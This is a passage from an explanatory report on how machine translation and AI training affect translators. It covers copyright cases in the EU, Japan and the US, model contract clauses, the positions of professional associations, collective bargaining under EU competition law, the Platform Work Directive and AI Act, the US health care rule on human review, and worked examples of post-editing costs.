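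The EU's highest court is now considering whether the exception covers training a language model, in a case that a Hungarian web publisher, Like Company, brought against Google. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, concluded that it generally does. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thought the training questions were hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar (2026) warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on such questions were provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

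If they agree with him, European translators will depend on the opt-out, but only the rights holder can use it. For a freelancer who accepted terms like Acolad's, the rights holder is the agency or its client.

Japanese law is more permissive. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis when nobody is going to read or enjoy the work, and it has no opt-out. Yamada calls this "appropriation without consumption", since a developer may take value from a translation precisely because nobody reads it. But the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder, and under official guidance from 2024 the exception does not cover further training on a few works by one creator to reproduce the creative expression those works share. To rely on these limits, a translator would still have to own the copyright and prove that the developer had used the translation.

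American courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use", which needs no permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, though one of them held that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine. Its contractor had used thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' legal research service Westlaw to write questions for the training data. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

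The ruling is encouraging for translators in two ways. The court found a "creative spark" in the summaries by Westlaw's editors, even though they generally follow the judge's words, as a technical translator follows the source text. It also counted direct competition against the developer, and a translation system competes directly with translators. However, ROSS's program did not generate text, so other courts may treat language models differently. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That doctrine matters a great deal for translated manuals, because an instruction such as "press the green button" can be put into French in only a few ways.

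Thomson Reuters could sue because it owned the headnotes. The editors who wrote them were not parties to the case, and a freelancer who has assigned the rights in a translation to an agency is in much the same position. If an outside developer trains on that translation without permission, any claim belongs to the agency or the client. If the agency does the training, it is using rights it already owns. Literary translators who keep their copyright have the most to gain from the ruling, if they can show that a developer used their books.

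## Contracts, bargaining and law that could change the terms

Freelancers who have signed terms like Acolad's have little hope of recovering their rights in court, but they can ask for different terms on the next job. Literary translators are best placed to do this because they negotiate a separate contract for each book.

### Clauses for book contracts

The Authors Guild (2023), an American writers' organisation, has drafted clauses on AI for its model contracts for books and literary translations. Under its *Translator Book Contract*, a publisher cannot require a translator to use generative AI or to start from AI-generated text. In return, the translator must tell the publisher about any AI-generated text in the manuscript and keep it below an agreed limit. The Guild suggests 5 percent.

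This clause would stop a publisher from turning a translation into a post-editing job after the translator has signed. It would not have protected the Harlequin translators, because their publisher had no obligation to offer them more books.

The 5 percent limit also applies to translators who want to use a machine draft. In an 80,000-word novel it allows 4,000 words of AI text, and the clause does not specify whether a machine's sentence still counts after a translator has edited it. Even the translators who rewrote more than half of GPT-4's draft of Margaret Atwood's novel would probably have far exceeded the limit. A translator who wants to work that way would have to negotiate a higher limit.

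Another clause, in the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, requires the publisher to get the author's written consent before translating the book with AI. A human translator may still use AI as a tool, provided that the translation "substantially comprises human creation" and the translator controls and approves each word. Authors may have more power than translators because the publisher wants their book. But the clause helps translators only if authors withhold consent, and an author may well agree to AI if the alternative is no translation. The Guild accepts that AI will bring some books into more languages.

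The Guild says publishers are free to adopt its clauses and that most trade publishers have no framework for AI rights yet. It doesn't report how many have accepted the clauses, and the translator's clause sets no fee, so there is no evidence that the clause has raised anyone's pay.

Commercial freelancers have fewer chances to propose a clause because the agency usually writes the terms. Those who can negotiate might borrow another idea from the Guild's translation contract. If a publisher asks for a sample translation before signing, that sample defines what counts as acceptable work. A post-editing contract could use a sample of the machine draft in the same way. The translator and agency would agree a price based on 500 words of the draft, and the translator could return to the full rate if the rest were worse. The agency would need some protection against translators who call every draft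 bad, such as a second opinion from another linguist.

### Positions of the professional associations

The International Federation of Translators (FIT), the umbrella body for national associations, claimed in 2024 to represent more than 65,000 translators, interpreters and terminologists in over 65 countries. FIT (2021), a position paper on post-editing, argues that full post-editing requires all the skills of a professional translator and some further ones, as revising a colleague's work does. It says clients should pay accordingly, agree precise editing instructions with the post-editor and be told about the dangers of light post-editing. If a draft needs extensive changes, FIT suggests that a new human translation may be cheaper.

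Taken literally, FIT's position means post-editors should earn at least as much per hour as translators. But in 2024, three years after FIT approved the paper, Belgian agencies still usually discounted post-editing by about 40 percent.

FIT has no power to make agencies comply. Its members can quote the paper when they turn down a low offer, which helps most if they have other work. Standards have more force because clients can write them into contracts. According to FIT's summary of its 2017 paper on standards, listed in its *Position and Discussion Papers*, the law does not require anyone to follow them, but more and more clients require it. However, the ISO standard for post-editing covers skills and quality, so an agency could meet it and still pay its post-editors badly.

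FIT updated its position on machine translation in June 2025 to take account of language models, and AUSIT, Australia's association, built on the update in its own 45-page statement (2025). AVTE, a European federation of audiovisual translators, had already made more specific demands in its *Machine Translation Manifesto* (2022). It asked for adequate pay for translation and for training machine translation systems, recognition of subtitlers as authors, and changes to the output that companies expect of post-editors. Four years later, Petr Čermoch described a steep cut in subtitling rates, so the manifesto has evidently not stopped such cuts.

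Some campaigners appeal to buyers instead. Global Voices' *‘We think humans should be doing the actual creation work'* (2025) is an interview with Tina Julsgaard of FairLoc, which promotes certification for human translation. A games company could use a certificate to advertise that people translated its game, as coffee brands advertise fair trade. This can work only where customers care who did the translation, and few dishwasher buyers care who translated the manual.

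Customers would also need to know when a machine did the work. Simard (2024), in *Should Machine Translation be Labelled as AI-Generated Content?*, points out that the Canadian government, in its guide to generative AI, tells institutions to inform readers of AI-generated messages but does not specifically address machine translation. The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for a post-editor, though not for a translation from scratch.

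### Negotiating rates together

A translator who refuses a job has little effect when another freelancer will take it, so some translators want to act together. The conference abstract *Whistleblowing on AI* calls collective resistance and awareness the only possible answers to agencies that impose machine translation and cut rates.

Competition law hinders collective bargaining by freelance translators because it treats two who agree never to post-edit for less than €0.08 a word like two petrol stations that agree on a price. The ban protects buyers from cartels, but it also leaves each freelancer to negotiate with agencies alone.

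The European Commission relaxed its approach in September 2022 with guidelines on the "solo self-employed", people who have no employer and rely mainly on their own labour. They may reach a collective agreement with a client if they earn at least half of their annual work income from that client, do similar work alongside its employees, or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also promised not to act against agreements between other solo self-employed people and a client that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

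Most translators probably depend on the Commission's promise. The average respondent in the French survey got 43 percent of their turnover from agencies, usually several of them, so few would earn half their income from a single agency. The promise covers large agencies but not the smallest, and it binds only the Commission, so a national authority or a court could still object. An association that fixed a minimum price for its members without a client's agreement would still be taking a risk.

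A collective agreement could tie the discount to the time translators save. In the example below, a freelancer translates 300 words an hour from scratch at the Belgian agency rate of €0.10 a word, and a machine draft cuts the time by 31 percent, the average in Merali's experiment. The last column leaves out the cost of the software.

| 10,000 words | Fee | Translator earns per hour | Agency or client saves |
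|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from scratch | €1,000 | €30 | – |
| Post-edited at 60% of the full price | €600 | €26 | €400 |
| Post-edited at 69%, the break-even price | €690 | €30 | €310 |
| Post-edited at 84.5%, an equal split of the translator's gain | €845 | €37 | €155 |

The two sides would have to agree on who measures the saving, and measure it again whenever the agency changed its model. There is little sign that freelance translators have used the Commission's guidelines to reach such an agreement. One obstacle may be that they rarely know who else works for the same agency.

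The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood screenwriters, won an agreement on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Studios must tell writers when they hand over AI-generated material, and cannot require them to use AI. Studios normally pay less for a rewrite than for a first script, but they cannot pay the lower fee for reworking an AI-written draft. Translators want much the same terms. The screenwriters could strike because they work as employees under the agreement and the studios needed them. The closest equivalent in translation is the unionised staff of Canada's Translation Bureau, whose new round of bargaining has only begun.

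### The EU's platform and AI laws

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive is known for its effect on delivery riders and drivers, but it also covers work done entirely online. It defines a digital labour platform as a company that provides a service at a customer's request and at least partly by electronic means, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor the work or make decisions about it.

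This definition would not cover an agency whose project managers email freelancers and choose among them by hand. It may well cover one whose software offers jobs to the highest-scoring freelancers, tracks their speed and calculates their fees. Many agencies do some of each, so courts and national authorities will have to decide which of them it covers.

The directive's best-known rule presumes that a person is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Few translators with several clients and free choice of hours are likely to qualify. The rules on automated systems may be more useful to such translators, since they also protect people who are truly self-employed. A platform must tell translators what decisions its systems make or support, including decisions on the price of a job, and the main factors the systems take into account. Translators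 can ask for an explanation of a decision, and must get written reasons if the platform closes their account or refuses to pay.

For a post-editor, this could mean learning how the software calculated a 40 percent discount. The directive also bars platforms from using these systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state. A platform that copied the CHORUS editing tool, which estimates a translator's stress from their pauses and typing, would probably break that rule. But the directive sets no minimum rate for freelancers and gives translators no right to refuse a machine draft and keep the job. It is also too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

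The AI Act is even less help to translators who object to machine drafts. It requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that assign tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate performance. Translating a manual is not on the list, so an employer can introduce a translation model without triggering this duty.

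The same employer would have to tell its translators if a system ranked them by the errors software finds in their work. Freelancers ranked this way should find out too, because the Act separately requires companies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027. Even then, companies will only have to inform people, not ask for their agreement.

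### Human review in American health care

A law can also require a person to check a machine translation. In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care, and a 2024 rule under it covers virtually every organisation in the health system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025). Under the rule, hospitals, clinics and insurers must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The full wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*.

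There is good reason for the rule. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which quality estimation helped doctors judge when to rely on a machine translation but missed the errors most dangerous to patients. The paper also cites a survey of 2,520 people working in British public services. A third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had any training, and many used their own devices and public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

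The American rule guarantees some paid work for translators but does not set the price or the time allowed. It also allows hospitals to start from a machine draft, so most of that work is likely to be post-editing. The agency LanguageLine advertises its post-editing service on its website as a way to comply with the rule's review requirement. The rule does not help translators avoid post-editing, though a reviewer whose approval the hospital legally needs may be able to ask for better terms.

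The 2024 rule's requirement for human review was still in the federal code in July 2026, despite a hostile political climate. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights group, describes the Justice Department's 2025 guidance as an attack on translation and interpreting services, but says it leaves civil rights law in place. A federal court has struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026).

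In October 2026 the health department removed "disparate impact" from its rules under Title VI, an older civil rights law, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. It is unclear whether this change will weaken the translation requirement, which belongs to a separate rule. If the department does not enforce that requirement, it would do little for patients or translators.

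### Translators as designers

Other researchers want to change the tools. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites Jiménez-Crespo's argument that translators resist translation software partly because they have had little involvement in designing it. A survey article, *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, argues for consulting professionals early, because mistakes are expensive to fix once a system is in place. It also found that professionals' main worries about an AI-driven future were the long-standing problems of machine translation and post-editing.

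Carpuat and colleagues describe how developers could involve users throughout a tool's development. Researchers first study what people need, then let them try existing tools and suggest changes, and test each new version with them. In the machine manual job, translators might ask to see which sentences the second model had rewritten, or to unlock a segment that contradicts their own terminology. An engineer who measures only speed would probably not think of either request.

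Carpuat and colleagues point out that as early as 1980, the computer scientist Martin Kay proposed a cooperative system as an alternative to replacing translators. They also cite an estimate that 99.97 percent of the people who use machine translation are not professional translators. Machine translation had more than a billion users in 2021, so roughly 300,000 of them were professionals, and a company that makes a general chatbot has little commercial reason to consult them. Most of Carpuat and colleagues' recommendations are for the public.

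Companies sell translation software to professionals, but often an agency buys it and freelancers have to use it. Chechelnitsky and colleagues suggest tools that offer a range of possible translations, or links to earlier texts, instead of one draft to fix. These tools would leave more of the decision to the translator, but they might also take longer to use. An agency that pays by the word has no reason to care about the extra time unless translators refuse the work.

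The interviews behind CHORUS are a small example of translators taking part in a tool's design. Three of the six translators worked for clients and three for vendors, and all had at least six years' experience. Each translated a sentence while thinking aloud and then described an ideal tool. But the interviews gave them no say in who could see the tool's records of their effort, or in what happens to their rates once they work faster. An agency that adopted CHORUS could lower its prices.

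Translators' impressions are not always a reliable guide to designing tools. The DUAL-T project, summarised on CORDIS, the EU's research database, involved literary translators and a company that makes literary translation technology. Post-editing took less time and effort than working in Microsoft Word or in translation software, but the translators tended to think Word was the fastest. Developers therefore need to measure the work as well as ask translators about it. A tool that saves time may still take away the part of the job that translators enjoy.

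*Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) continues an account of an interpreter who made a working tool for their own booth. A translator with direct clients could do something similar and would control both the settings and the data, but one who has to log in to an agency's platform could not use their own tool there.

### Cost, raw machine output and work abroad

Agencies or their clients would have to pay for better terms. The 10,000-word job pays the translator €600 at the Belgian post-editing rate. If the agency keeps the 38 percent margin typical of the European survey and has no other direct costs, the client pays about €968. Raising the translator's fee to the break-even €690 would cut the agency's margin to 29 percent. If the agency raised its price to keep its 38 percent margin, the client would pay €1,113, or 15 percent more. Under the equal split, the client's bill would rise by 41 percent.

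An agency with a large client might absorb the smaller increase, but probably not the larger one. An agency that raised its prices alone could lose work to competitors. That risk is the best argument for an agreement that covers many agencies.

But even an agreement across the whole trade would cover only work that clients still pay people to do. A higher post-editing price would lead some clients to publish the unedited machine draft, especially now that drafts in major languages are good. For an internal memo this may do no harm, and few translators would miss the job. The danger is greater when a missing "not" could injure someone and the client cannot read the translation. For these texts, a legal duty to have a person check the translation is more useful than an agreed price, because it removes the cheapest option for every competitor at once.

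A duty to review is expensive too. At the rates in the earlier pricing example, a 500-word sheet of discharge instructions would cost $60 to translate from scratch and $30 to post-edit. A hospital that needs twenty different sheets a day would spend $600 a day to post-edit them. If it cannot afford this, staff may give patients an unchecked translation or nothing in writing. The hospital can limit the cost by translating its standard paragraphs once and having someone check only what is specific to each patient.

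Clients can also move the work abroad. Merali recruited through online marketplaces, which shows how easily a company can hire across borders. Translators into Spanish, French or English are more exposed to this than translators into Danish or Czech, since few people outside Denmark or the Czech Republic write those languages professionally. The Platform Work Directive protects only people who work in the EU, and the American health rule requires reviewers to be qualified but does not require them to live in the United States.

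Moving work abroad can benefit translators there. A skilled translator in Cairo or Bogotá may be glad of a rate that a Belgian would refuse, and rules that kept the work in Belgium would protect the Belgian but deny the other translator the job. Terms that apply wherever the translator lives would avoid this. For example, a streaming service could require all its subtitling agencies to pay a minimum rate per minute of video and to disclose machine drafts. Subtitlers in France already meet a Netflix representative, whom they could ask for such terms.
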